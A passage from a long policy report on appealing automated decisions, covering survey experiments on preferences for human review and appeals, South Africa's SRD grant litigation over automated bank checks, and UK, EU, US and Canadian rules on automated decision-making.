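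An unplanned comparison fits even less well with the idea that people want a human to correct errors. When the AI screens applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects and so cannot save a qualified applicant from wrongful rejection at that stage, as they could if the AI only made suggestions. Yet respondents preferred the AI making suggestions by just 3 points, and the gap did not grow as errors became more common. Either they wanted a human for some other reason, or many of them did not think through what the human would be able to see.

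### What the test leaves open

The experiment cannot rule out that error correction plays a part. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt an appeal more when the system makes more mistakes, because an employer that tolerates a 30% error rate may not seem likely to review decisions again carefully. The appeal would then have more mistakes to correct but seem less likely to correct them, and the two effects could cancel out. Applicants may also take the existence of an appeal as a hint that the system makes fewer mistakes than its stated error rate suggests.

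The lowest error rate was 10%, so even the most accurate system made mistakes that an appeal could correct. A system that never made errors would have given a clearer test, but few respondents would have believed in it. The description also omitted how well the re-review worked, how long it took and how much effort it required.

Respondents may instead have counted each system's attractive features without considering how they would work together. They did notice the error rates, since they chose systems with a 10% error rate about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a 20% rate and 36% for a 30% rate. But it is easier to notice that an employer makes many mistakes than to work out what this implies for the value of an appeal.

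Earlier research gives the error-correction account some support. According to Wang and colleagues, Nussberger and co-authors (2022) found that people valued being able to understand an AI's decisions whatever its accuracy, but rated this as less important when accuracy was higher. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found that fair procedures matter most to people who get bad outcomes. None of the job seekers had just been rejected by the systems they were comparing, and someone who had might see an appeal differently.

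People probably value appeals for more than the mistakes they could fix, but it is less clear what else they value. Wang and colleagues did not measure feelings of respect, and they acknowledge that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern. Surveys of preferences also cannot show whether human reviewers actually correct errors.

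### Comparing two complete systems

An employer or agency has to choose a whole system, and the estimates can give a first idea of how people would compare two. Suppose neither has an opt-out or a bias audit. System A is accurate and fully automated. System B makes more mistakes but has a human decision-maker and an appeal. The points below measure each feature against a system in which AI decides alone, wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants and offers no explanation or appeal.

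| Feature | System A | Points | System B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | 0 | AI suggests, human decides | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections | 10% | 28.5 | 30% | 0 |
| Explanation | Yes | 12.8 | No | 0 |
| Appeal | No | 0 | Yes | 15.6 |
| Total | | 41.3 | | 44.3 |

System B is ahead by 3 points, so about 53% of choices should go to B and 47% to A.

Qualified applicants might still do worse under B. Out of every 100 of them, A wrongly rejects 10 and B wrongly rejects 30. Appeals under B would have to overturn 20 of those 30 rejections to match A. If only half of the 30 people appealed, B would leave 15 wrongly rejected, more than A, even if every appeal succeeded.

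The sum is only approximate, because adding AMCEs assumes that each feature is worth the same whatever else the system offers. This assumption fails at the extremes. The average system in the experiment had features worth about 56 points more than those of the worst possible system. Since the average system wins 50% of its comparisons, the worst one would have to win about −6% (50 minus 56), which is impossible.

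Interactions also affect the comparison between A and B. At a 30% error rate, human involvement was worth about 3 points less than its average, so the total for B is too high. Because of the same interaction, cutting errors was worth about 3 points less than its average when AI decided alone, so the total for A is also too high. These corrections roughly cancel out here, but they would not if both systems had a 30% error rate and only one had a human. Wang and colleagues examined features only two at a time, so their results cannot show whether a human, an appeal and an explanation together are worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

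### From job applications to public decisions

Ruth cannot take her claim to another government the way a job seeker can apply to another employer. An employer with one vacancy also has to turn away most qualified applicants, whereas a benefit agency should pay everyone who qualifies. A wrongful refusal is therefore easier to identify in Ruth's case, and an appeal can correct it completely. People might care more about error correction in public services than in hiring for these reasons, but the experiment with job seekers cannot test that.

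In the British permit experiment of Horvath and colleagues, removing the right to appeal made respondents 9 to 12 points less likely to choose a public system, which is fairly close to the 16 points an appeal added in hiring. People thus seem to value an appeal in both settings, whether for its own sake or for other reasons. But the two groups ranked the human safeguards differently. US job seekers cared much more about having a human decision-maker than about an appeal, while British respondents cared much more about the appeal than about the human share of the first decision.

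The descriptions may explain much of this difference. The British respondents read that humans contributed a share of a decision, such as 75%, which left it unclear who was in charge, while the job seekers read that a human decides. It would therefore be risky to tell a government that citizens value a human in the first decision twice as much as an appeal.

Use of a system is also a poor guide to whether people accept it. On five-point scales, the job seekers averaged 2.85 on whether employers have the right to decide with AI, but 3.24 on whether they would apply to such employers. About 8% doubted the employers' right but intended to apply anyway. People have even less choice where the state is the only provider, so a large number of claims is not evidence that claimants consider the process legitimate.

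### Persuading the reviewer

The hiring experiment always sent appeals to a human, so it could not show how much the identity of the reviewer matters. Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso studied this in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), with participants in the position of rejected borrowers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, participants cared more about the type of review and its speed than about who carried it out.

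This makes sense for someone in Ruth's position, because her rent is due every month and a slow review by a sympathetic official could leave her worse off than a quick one by software. It also suggests that "human review" is too vague a promise, since an official who reads the file alone and sends a second letter may give a claimant little that a program could not.

*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) examines why people tend to prefer human reviewers. Its explanation, which is close to Thibaut and Walker's, is that people want control over the process because control improves their chance of a favourable result, and that they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm.

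In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the decision and helped ensure understanding. The researchers could not randomly assign desire for control, so a related trait might explain part of the relationship.

This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people valued an appeal no more when there were more errors to reverse. But an applicant whom the system judged correctly may also hope to persuade a human reviewer, and that hope does not depend on how often the system is wrong. People could therefore value an appeal for entirely self-interested reasons and still produce the experiment's result, which is evidence against a simple wish to have errors corrected but not against a wish to influence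 the reviewer.

How people influence a reviewer matters a good deal for a public body. When Ruth shows an official her payslip, the official learns something relevant and should change the decision. When another claimant succeeds because he is confident and well spoken, the review becomes less fair to claimants who are neither. Both claimants would probably say they liked having a human to talk to. Requiring reviewers to record which new fact or argument changed the result would help separate the two cases, although it would not stop a reviewer from finding one claimant's facts more believable than another's.

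### Individual circumstances and dignity

Some people object to automated decisions even when they have no particular error in mind. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a small British city while they worked through 15 invented cases about loans, promotions at work, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. In every case, a computer decided against the person concerned. Most cases came with one of four kinds of explanation, and some came with none.

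Many participants first reacted to how impersonal the process was. One said sarcastically that being refused a promotion by a machine would make an employee feel valued. Another complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". These comments fit Lind and Tyler's emphasis on standing, although the complaint about negotiation could equally come from someone who wants to change the result.

Participants also objected to judging a person by what similar people had done. One said it was perhaps unfair to compare an employee with others and look at the statistics, because "he isn't the same person". Another pointed out that an applicant who had failed to repay a loan might have become terminally ill. Participants objected less to judging people by their own past behaviour. One accepted refusing a loan to a man who had already shown he could not pay back his debts.

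People who want individual treatment do not always want a human to provide it. One participant thought the bank should ask more questions or "just make the algorithm more complicated". That would be enough in Ruth's case, where the scheme has a clear rule about one-off payments and the software failed to apply it. It would help less when a claimant has a problem that nobody anticipated when writing the form. An official can ask about something that is not on the form, provided the rules allow the official to consider the answer.

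The interviews illustrate these concerns well but give little idea of how common they are. Fifteen of the 19 participants had a university degree, and they were judging decisions about invented people. The team had also planned to measure whether decisions treated people with dignity and respect, which organisational psychologists call interactional justice, but dropped the standard questions because people in early testing found them hard to apply to a computer. The later online surveys therefore measured whether people understood a decision and thought it fair and deserved, but not whether they found it degrading.

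In those surveys, the kind of explanation made little difference when each of 325 people saw only one kind. It mattered mainly in a smaller study, where 65 people could compare several kinds. A claimant normally receives one letter with one explanation, so improving the style of that explanation may do little for someone who feels that nobody has listened.

In the holiday-rental experiment, the decision-maker's goodwill mattered much less to fairness ratings than ability and integrity did. This is another reason to be cautious about treating dignity as the reason people want a human reviewer. People may mention a machine's coldness first and still base their overall judgement on other things.

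### Applicants who cannot contest alone

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when poor applicants try to challenge decisions about land and housing, whereas surveys usually describe an appeal as something a person can simply use. The study is based on interviews with applicants, officials and people who help with applications in the metropolitan areas of Chennai in India and Boston in the United States. No algorithms were involved in either place. People already made the decisions and heard the objections, which is what many survey respondents ask for.

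The applicants in the Indian case were from Irula communities, which are among India's historically marginalised Indigenous groups. They were applying for a free *patta*, a land deed they needed before they could build a house. Officials commonly asked for bribes before they would acknowledge an application, and some claimed they had never received it. Women in one village said that, unlike educated people, they could not "speak well or courageously" to officials. Residents of another village said a local leader had pushed them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election.

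These officials were open to influence, which is what Lyons and colleagues' participants liked about human reviewers, but the applicants were badly placed to influence them. Much of the influence came from workers at a local non-governmental organisation, who went with applicants to meetings, kept dated copies of applications and asked officials to sign the copies at each follow-up visit. They also took applications to the district's most senior official, who could publicly order a subordinate to deal with them.

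Housing applicants in the Boston area had a formal right to appeal, but some were afraid to use it. One woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, did not want to appeal when the housing authority refused her claim to priority, because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to cause trouble. A case manager who helped clients get housing explained the decision and guided her through the appeal, and she won. She still did not understand why the authority had refused her, and she said she would not appeal again.

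Her case complicates the usual list of what an appeal requires. Explanations matter because someone has to know what to challenge, but in her case that person was the case manager. A much better letter from the agency might not have made her any more willing to appeal. An opinion survey would probably have counted her as someone who does not want an appeal.

Help also affected what happened at the hearing. A lawyer in the Boston area described tenants at risk of losing their housing who simply apologised and promised it would not happen again. With a lawyer, the same tenant might present a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a reason to expect the problem to stop. Another lawyer said applicants often had a good legal argument without knowing the term for it. Housing agencies are not supposed to insist on particular words, but he had found them less likely to help people who did not use the right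 terms. A hearing officer said representation could keep a hearing on track, but that she decided on legal grounds and not on how people came across. Both accounts can be true, because even a hearing officer who follows the law exactly can only assess the arguments somebody makes.

Karusala and colleagues call this kind of support accompaniment, a term from the physician Paul Farmer's work in global health. It means staying with a task until the person who needs help considers it finished. They argue that public bodies that adopt algorithms should take on more of this work by preventing wrongful refusals and making them easier to contest. The researchers had no comparable group of applicants without help, so the interviews cannot show how many more appeals would succeed with it. Legal services were also scarce, and most of those in the Boston area concentrated on people about to lose their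 homes, which left fewer to help people whose applications had failed.

One applicant's account supports unusually directly the idea that people want more from a hearing than a better result. The housing authority had ended her rental voucher, and she eventually accepted that she had no legal defence. She still wished an advocate had been with her at the appeal, which intimidated her. She said that with an advocate she would still have lost the voucher but would have kept her dignity.

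## The path of an appeal, from notice to remedy

Some of the Boston housing applicants had a right to appeal but did not use it. Fear is one of the reasons people drop out between a refusal and a remedy. Most appeals roughly follow the steps below, though agencies merge or skip some of them.

| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | Why people drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The decision | The agency | A message with the result and, under some laws, the fact that software was involved | The message never arrives or leaves out the software |
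| Reasons | The data and the rule | The agency | An explanation | It is too vague to contest |
| Filing | An objection, with evidence if the rules allow it | The decision subject or a helper | A registered appeal | Deadlines, online forms, fear, lack of help |
| Interim position | The pending appeal | The agency, tribunal or court | Payments continue or stop | People cannot wait without the money |
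| Internal review | The file and any new evidence | Another official in the same body | The same decision or a new one | People take a second refusal as final |
| Tribunal or court | The file, evidence and legal argument | An independent member or a judge | A binding ruling | Queues, cost, another form |
| Remedy | The ruling | The agency | Money, or a fresh decision | The agency pays late or refuses again |
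| Correction for others | A pattern of errors | The agency, often under outside pressure | New rules, data or software | People who never appealed hear nothing |

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had problems at nearly every step, and a court has examined them in detail.

### How South Africa vetted applicants

The government launched the grant in May 2020 for adults of working age who could not support themselves. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month to roughly 8 million people. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how applicants were vetted. From April 2022, people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) could ask them to make a declaration and answer a questionnaire, and then ran two automated checks.

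The first check searched government records on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity for signs of other income. The second queried the applicant's bank for the total deposited that month. Anyone with more than R624 in deposits failed. If the two checks gave different results, the bank result decided the outcome.

Both checks had serious defects. The databases could still list people as students or insured workers long after they had stopped being so, and the bank check counted every deposit, whatever it was for. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf.

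Nomsa, a hypothetical applicant, earns nothing, but her brother sends R900 through her account to pay for their mother's medicine. The bank check finds the R900, and SASSA refuses her application. Software made the same kind of mistake with Ruth Daly's back wages.

When the April 2022 rules took effect, monthly applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The software cannot account for all of that drop, because the same rules also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. The government later raised the threshold to R624 to settle another lawsuit.

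### Notice and reasons

People who don't know that software made a decision about them are unlikely to ask what data it used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to disclose that they make automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), most people discover such a decision by using their right of access, so they have to ask for their data first. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to keep a trade secret, it must put that claim to an authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

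UK law puts more of the burden on the decision-maker. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, introduced by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, requires organisations to give people information about each significant automated decision. It also gives people the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these safeguards in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation has to explain the particular result and, at the same time, how to challenge it. Repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. The organisation should also list the contributing factors and say whether another organisation's data influenced the decision.

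Such a letter would have shown Ruth the €1,900 average. Nomsa needs to see the R900 deposit, because a message that her income is too high would not show her which payment caused the problem.

Under an unusual exception for UK law enforcement, police may withhold all four safeguards if, for example, providing them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The person may therefore get a human review without knowing about the original decision.

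In South Africa, the state's lawyer told the appeal court in August 2026 that rejected SRD grant applicants learn why they were turned down. The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, argued that a bare online rejection is unconstitutional and that people need individual reasons they can understand (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

### The decisions that the law leaves out

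Whether someone has a specific right to human review often depends on how much an official contributed to the first decision. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and a right to contest, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
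| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk AI systems, including hybrid decisions | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Original start date was 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
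| US Office of Management and Budget, memorandum M-25-21 | Federal decisions with significant effects for which AI output is a principal basis | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Issued in April 2025, with a year for agencies to comply |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions that software makes or helps to make | Notice, an explanation and information about recourse | In force since 2019, revised in 2025 |

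Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It requires a right to human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. Benefit agencies will usually rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. Claimants in different EU countries can therefore have quite different rights.

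The UK used to have the same article. Its replacement permits most automated decisions as long as the safeguards are in place. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, which matters for disability benefits. The new articles do not apply to decisions made before February 2026.

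Neither version covers decisions with meaningful human involvement. The ICO distinguishes involvement, which happens during the decision, from intervention, which happens afterwards at the person's request. If an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, the person has no right to human intervention under Article 22C, however serious its effects are.

Suppose Ruth's agency were British and had an official approve its letters. If he clicked "approve" on hundreds of them an hour, the decision would still count as solely automated and Ruth would keep her rights. But she would see his name on the letter and have no easy way to find out how little he had done. If he spent ten minutes on her file, accepted the €1,900 figure and refused her, his involvement would probably count as meaningful, so Article 22C would no longer protect her even though the mistake was the same.

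Ruth could still appeal under ordinary benefits law, which may be the better route. The gap matters most where the ordinary appeal is weak or does not exist. It also gives agencies a reason to describe a rushed human approval as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In December 2023 the European Court of Justice narrowed the gap somewhat by holding that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a benefits official nearly always follows could count as one. However, the case involved a score that one company produced and another used, so the ruling's effect on software inside a single agency is less clear.

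UK ministers, however, can widen the gap by declaring in regulations that particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. The rule for the intelligence services is already much looser, because a decision is not entirely automated if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A person in the role Baum and Laux call a "gate" would satisfy that rule without ever looking at a case.

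The AI Act and the North American rules avoid this problem because they also cover hybrid decisions, but each has limits. Article 86 of the AI Act provides an explanation but no review. It also applies only to AI systems, so it may not cover a simple program like the one that averaged Ruth's income. The US memorandum binds only federal agencies, while states run much of the welfare system, including Medicaid and food assistance. Canada's directive is also federal, but it has the strictest rule for decisions before any appeal. A human has to make the final decision when a system is in one of the two highest of the directive's four impact levels.

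*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission package from November 2025 that would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act. The package would postpone the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds used in public benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter but applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much it would help claimants in the meantime.

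The Commission has tried to move away from reading Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the EU institutions come next, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text.

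### Filing an appeal

South Africans had 90 days to appeal against a grant refusal and could do so only online, according to The Citizen's *Sassa turns down 10 million appeals* (about 2024). Appellants entered the identity or phone number from their original application, received a PIN on that phone and chose a reason from a list. They then waited up to 90 days for a text message.

The PIN creates a problem for anyone without a phone. The state argued in the High Court that applicants could borrow one from friends, relatives or their chief. An applicant who did so would presumably need the same phone again to appeal, and again to read the result. The judge, Leonard Twala, dismissed the argument about the chief's phone as irrelevant. He noted that eligible people in rural areas may have no smartphone, no computer skills and a poor network connection.

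The UK rules do not prescribe a form. The ICO says people may exercise their rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest a decision all at the same time, so a single letter could be enough. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the case is complex and it explains the delay. Its own spot checks cannot replace this process, because the person must be able to start the review.

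### Money during the appeal

For a new claimant, the refusal normally stands until someone changes it. If Nomsa waits 90 days for an answer, she goes without R1,110 and may have to borrow money for food. A loan paid into her bank account could then make her fail the next check.

People who already receive a benefit are sometimes better protected. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before the state stopped their payments. The ruling makes it much harder for a program to cut off thousands of people at once and leave them to appeal afterwards, but it did not give the same protection to first-time applicants. Some schemes that continue payments during an appeal reclaim the money from people who lose, and this risk can put people off appealing.

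Article 22C does not require the UK's public bodies to suspend a decision while they review it, but in its draft the ICO tells organisations to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate the effects within a certain time. A correct answer after three months may come too late for someone about to lose their home.

### A second look at the same data

South Africans could appeal to a formally independent tribunal. The minister responsible for social development appointed its members, who were professionals from outside SASSA and the department. But the tribunal could consider little more than what SASSA already had, because the regulations barred appellants from submitting any evidence they had not provided with their application, and the application form gave them no way to upload extra documents.

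The state's lawyer defended this arrangement in August 2026. He said that an unsuccessful applicant can correct the information in the relevant database, and that the tribunal then checks the databases to see whether the person qualified.

This could work for a former student whose name is still in the student-aid records, provided the other agency updates them in time. It doesn't help Nomsa, whose bank record correctly shows that the R900 arrived. She needs to explain why the money arrived, but the appeal gave her no way to do that, so even fair, independent members could still have to refuse her.

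Twala called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own databases. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow. The National Treasury argued that a wider one would deal with anyone the checks had wrongly excluded. Twala was not satisfied, because poor applicants would still suffer from the delay between application and appeal.

Outside reviews that take evidence can produce very different results. In Northern Ireland, claimants won 58.2% of benefit appeals with an oral hearing in 2025–26, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO) reviews councils' refusals of crisis and community care grants and, unusually for an ombudsman, can change those decisions. The SPSO's *Statistics 2025-26* (2026) show that it upheld 21% of the crisis grant reviews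 it decided and 56% of the community care grant reviews.

These figures don't prove that evidence or an oral hearing makes an appeal more likely to succeed, because they cover different benefits and people with strong cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing. A reviewer also needs the competence and authority to change the first decision. But when almost every appeal fails, as in South Africa, that is a reason to check whether the tribunal can get any new information.

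Outside review can also be slow. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* summarises official figures for the UK tribunals in the last quarter of 2025. Claimants lodged 38,000 social security appeals, 12% more than a year earlier, while the number the tribunals dealt with fell by 26%. The queue reached 99,000, equal to almost eight months of new appeals. Canada's federal Social Security Tribunal came closer to keeping up in 2025–26, receiving 6,614 appeals and concluding 6,222, according to its *Caseload statistics*.

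### What the High Court ordered

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, started their case in 2023. They challenged the grant's rules as a whole, which no individual appeal could do, and won on most points in January 2025. Twala ordered several changes to the way SASSA decides applications:

- People must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online.
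- "Income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments.
- "Financial support" means other regular payments that the person has a legal right to receive.
- The regulations allowing the database checks and the bank check are invalid.
- Appellants may submit new evidence.

The last change required only deleting "not" from the rule that appellants "may not" submit new evidence. Under the order, Nomsa could apply in person, her brother's R900 would not count as income, and if SASSA still refused her, she could explain the deposit on appeal.

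The judge struck down the bank check on the basis of the constitutional rights to equality and social security. He called the check "fully automated", but he did not need a special law on automated decisions to reach his ruling, so the government could not have saved the check by having an official approve the results. He also did not think human discretion would solve the problem, and he criticised the regulations for leaving officials to resolve conflicts between the two checks with no guidance except that the bank result takes priority.

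Twala's most serious finding was that the government used the online process and the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. It accepted that more than 18.3 million people might qualify, but budgeted for about 10.5 million. An agency in that position has little reason to learn from successful appeals, because every error it corrects for everybody adds to its costs.

Twala agreed with the government that a scheme on this scale needs protection against fraud, and he left the questionnaire in place. He found the grant amount and the income threshold unconstitutional because neither had kept up with the cost of living, but he did not set new amounts. He gave the minister four months to produce a plan for raising both.

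### Correcting the system for everyone else

The government appealed, which under South African law ordinarily suspends a court's order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The state's lawyers said that the department could never reach 15 million people a month through its staff, as it does through the online system. They also said that payments would stop if the court changed the verification method. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Roberts reports a lower estimate of R93 billion to R109 billion from the same hearing.

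These costs come mainly from paying larger grants to more people. Letting appellants explain a bank deposit would cost much less, although each successful appeal would add a grant. The judges asked whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. The state said SASSA offices had kiosks, but the applicants' lawyer replied that only some did.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, as Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The permanent income support policy meant to replace the grant has also been delayed, because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 in the meantime, and Nomsa could be refused today for the same reason as in 2023.

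An agency can correct its software without waiting for a court. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, because regular changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. In Ruth's case, the agency could search for other refusals in which a one-off payment raised the average, and reopen them without waiting for appeals. This monitoring depends on appeals being able to succeed. South Africa's tribunal overturned so few decisions that its results would have made the software appear to work very well.

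### How many people appeal, and how many win

At the August hearing, the applicants' lawyer said that there were a million grant appeals a month and that 99% failed. The state gave a figure of 15 million people, and roughly 8 million receive the grant. Together, these figures give a rough idea of the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Number a month | For every 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| People who apply | About 15 million | – |
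| Refusals | About 7 million | 1,000 |
| Appeals | About 1 million | 143 |
| Successful appeals | About 10,000 | 1.4 |

The funnel gives only an order of magnitude, because it assumes that everyone the system reaches is an applicant and because some of the appeals in a given month concern earlier refusals. The department's own figures, which The Citizen reported, are similar but not quite consistent with each other. The department said that about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded, which would be about 200,000, but also that it had approved about 112,000 in the last financial year. The two numbers may cover different periods.

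The applicants cited a 2021 study by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit, which suggested that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The rules have changed since then, so the figure may be out of date. But even if only one in ten of today's 7 million monthly refusals were wrong, that would be 700,000 mistakes a month. Appeals would correct at most 10,000 of them, or about one in 70.

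A low appeal rate does not show that an agency's decisions are sound, though agencies sometimes cite it as evidence that they are. In a hypothetical case, two agencies each refuse 1,000 people, and every appeal reaches the right result.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 400 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal and win | 40 | 40 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal and lose | 60 | 60 |
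| Appeal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 10 | 360 |

Agencies A and B receive the same number of appeals and the same share succeed, so these figures can't distinguish them, even though B makes eight times as many mistakes. Most people wrongly refused by A appeal, but nine out of ten of those wrongly refused by B do not, perhaps because the letters are vague or the claimants have no help.

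A better test is to take a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and decide them again carefully. In every 100 cases, the reviewers would find about one mistake in A and 40 in B. But they would need to look beyond the original data. Rereading Ruth's file would only confirm the €1,900 average, so somebody would have to ask her employer what the extra payment was for.

The success rate has the same weakness. It covers only people whose appeals reached a ruling, and they may have stronger cases, more help or more persistence than the rest. Neither Northern Ireland's 58.2% nor South Africa's 1% or 2% is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of all refusals that were wrong.

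### Complaints about something other than a refusal

Appeals could not help the many South Africans whose applications succeeded but whose money did not arrive. Both sides in the High Court accepted that between 10% and 15% of successful applicants were not paid in a given month. SASSA blamed early technical problems and people who had not supplied correct bank details or phone numbers. Twala declared the failure to pay unlawful and ordered SASSA to investigate and produce a plan.

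Governments increasingly collect grievances through central websites. India's Centralized Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS) is one of the largest. The World Bank's *CIVIC*, an article about redesigning such systems with AI, reports that CPGRAMS redressed over 11.2 million grievances between 2019 and 2024. This figure does not measure how many people got what they asked for or how many with a grievance never filed one.

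CPGRAMS has complicated forms and more than 18,000 subcategories of complaint. People who helped redesign it reported that street vendors used another app or local organisations instead. Civil society groups said that migrant and daily-wage workers who file a complaint and hear nothing do not try again. A portal like this can lose its least confident users first and then look more successful because the remaining users know how to use it.

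In June 2025, officials, developers and civil society groups met in New Delhi to build prototypes of a simpler complaint system. In one, people could complain by voice or in everyday language, and software would send a message such as "water not coming" to the right department. Others drafted replies for officials, let people follow their complaints and looked for recurring problems. Finding recurring problems could help agencies correct faults for people who have not complained. But the software could also send a complaint about an automated error to the wrong office.

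AI is also making complaints easier to write. Janina Boughey, an Australian legal scholar, writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaint bodies. A program that turns a person's story into a formal letter could help people like the Irula applicants, who said they could not speak well to officials. But officials need time to read each letter, including any parts that are irrelevant or that the program made up, so everyone else in the queue waits longer.

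The increase does not show up everywhere. Appeals to Canada's Social Security Tribunal fell in each of the last three years, from 7,058 in 2022–23 to 6,614 in 2025–26. In the UK, appeals about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, rose by 35% in the year to late 2025. AI may have contributed to that rise, but so may more refusals or worse decisions. An agency that attributes the whole rise to chatbots could miss a fault in its own system.

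## Whether offering an appeal makes automated decisions more acceptable

Nearly every appeal against a South African grant refusal fails, but knowing that an official would hear an objection might make people more willing to accept a decision by software, even if they never appeal. Experiments have had mixed results. In a study of loans, offering an appeal clearly raised fairness ratings. In a British study of welfare claims, it made no significant difference to whether people preferred AI or a public servant. Nor did an appeal improve the opinions of social media users who were contesting moderation decisions.

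### Speed against wrongful refusals

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept for faster welfare decisions. The first of their three studies used a sample of 987 Americans that resembled the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants compared a public servant who took eight weeks with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error rate, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

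The UK study asked 1,462 people about Universal Credit, which nearly half of them were claiming. Here the public servant took four weeks, and the AI program was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20% more wrongful refusals. In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them welfare claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs.

On average, Americans in the first study were willing to accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to get a decision a week sooner. In the UK, the figure was 5 points. A week was a quarter of the British wait but only an eighth of the American one, so the higher figure doesn't mean the British are more tolerant of mistakes. In all three studies, a 1% shorter wait made up for about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The match may be partly luck, because respondents may have read "5% more false rejections" as either five more in every hundred claims or a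 5% increase on the existing number.

If the British rate means five in every hundred, a decision one week sooner for everyone would offset 50 more wrongful refusals among 1,000 eligible people. Someone wrongly refused may then wait months for an appeal, so the trade-off looks much worse to anyone who expects to be among the 50.

These rates describe how people balance speed against errors, not whether they want AI at all. When the AI program was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly in favour of the public servant. A program that was a week faster but had a wrongful refusal rate 5 points higher would score about the same.

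### Claimants, and what other people think they want

Welfare claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to let AI decide. Their average answer was lower for all 36 American combinations and all 20 British ones. The gap was modest, averaging 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK on a 100-point scale.

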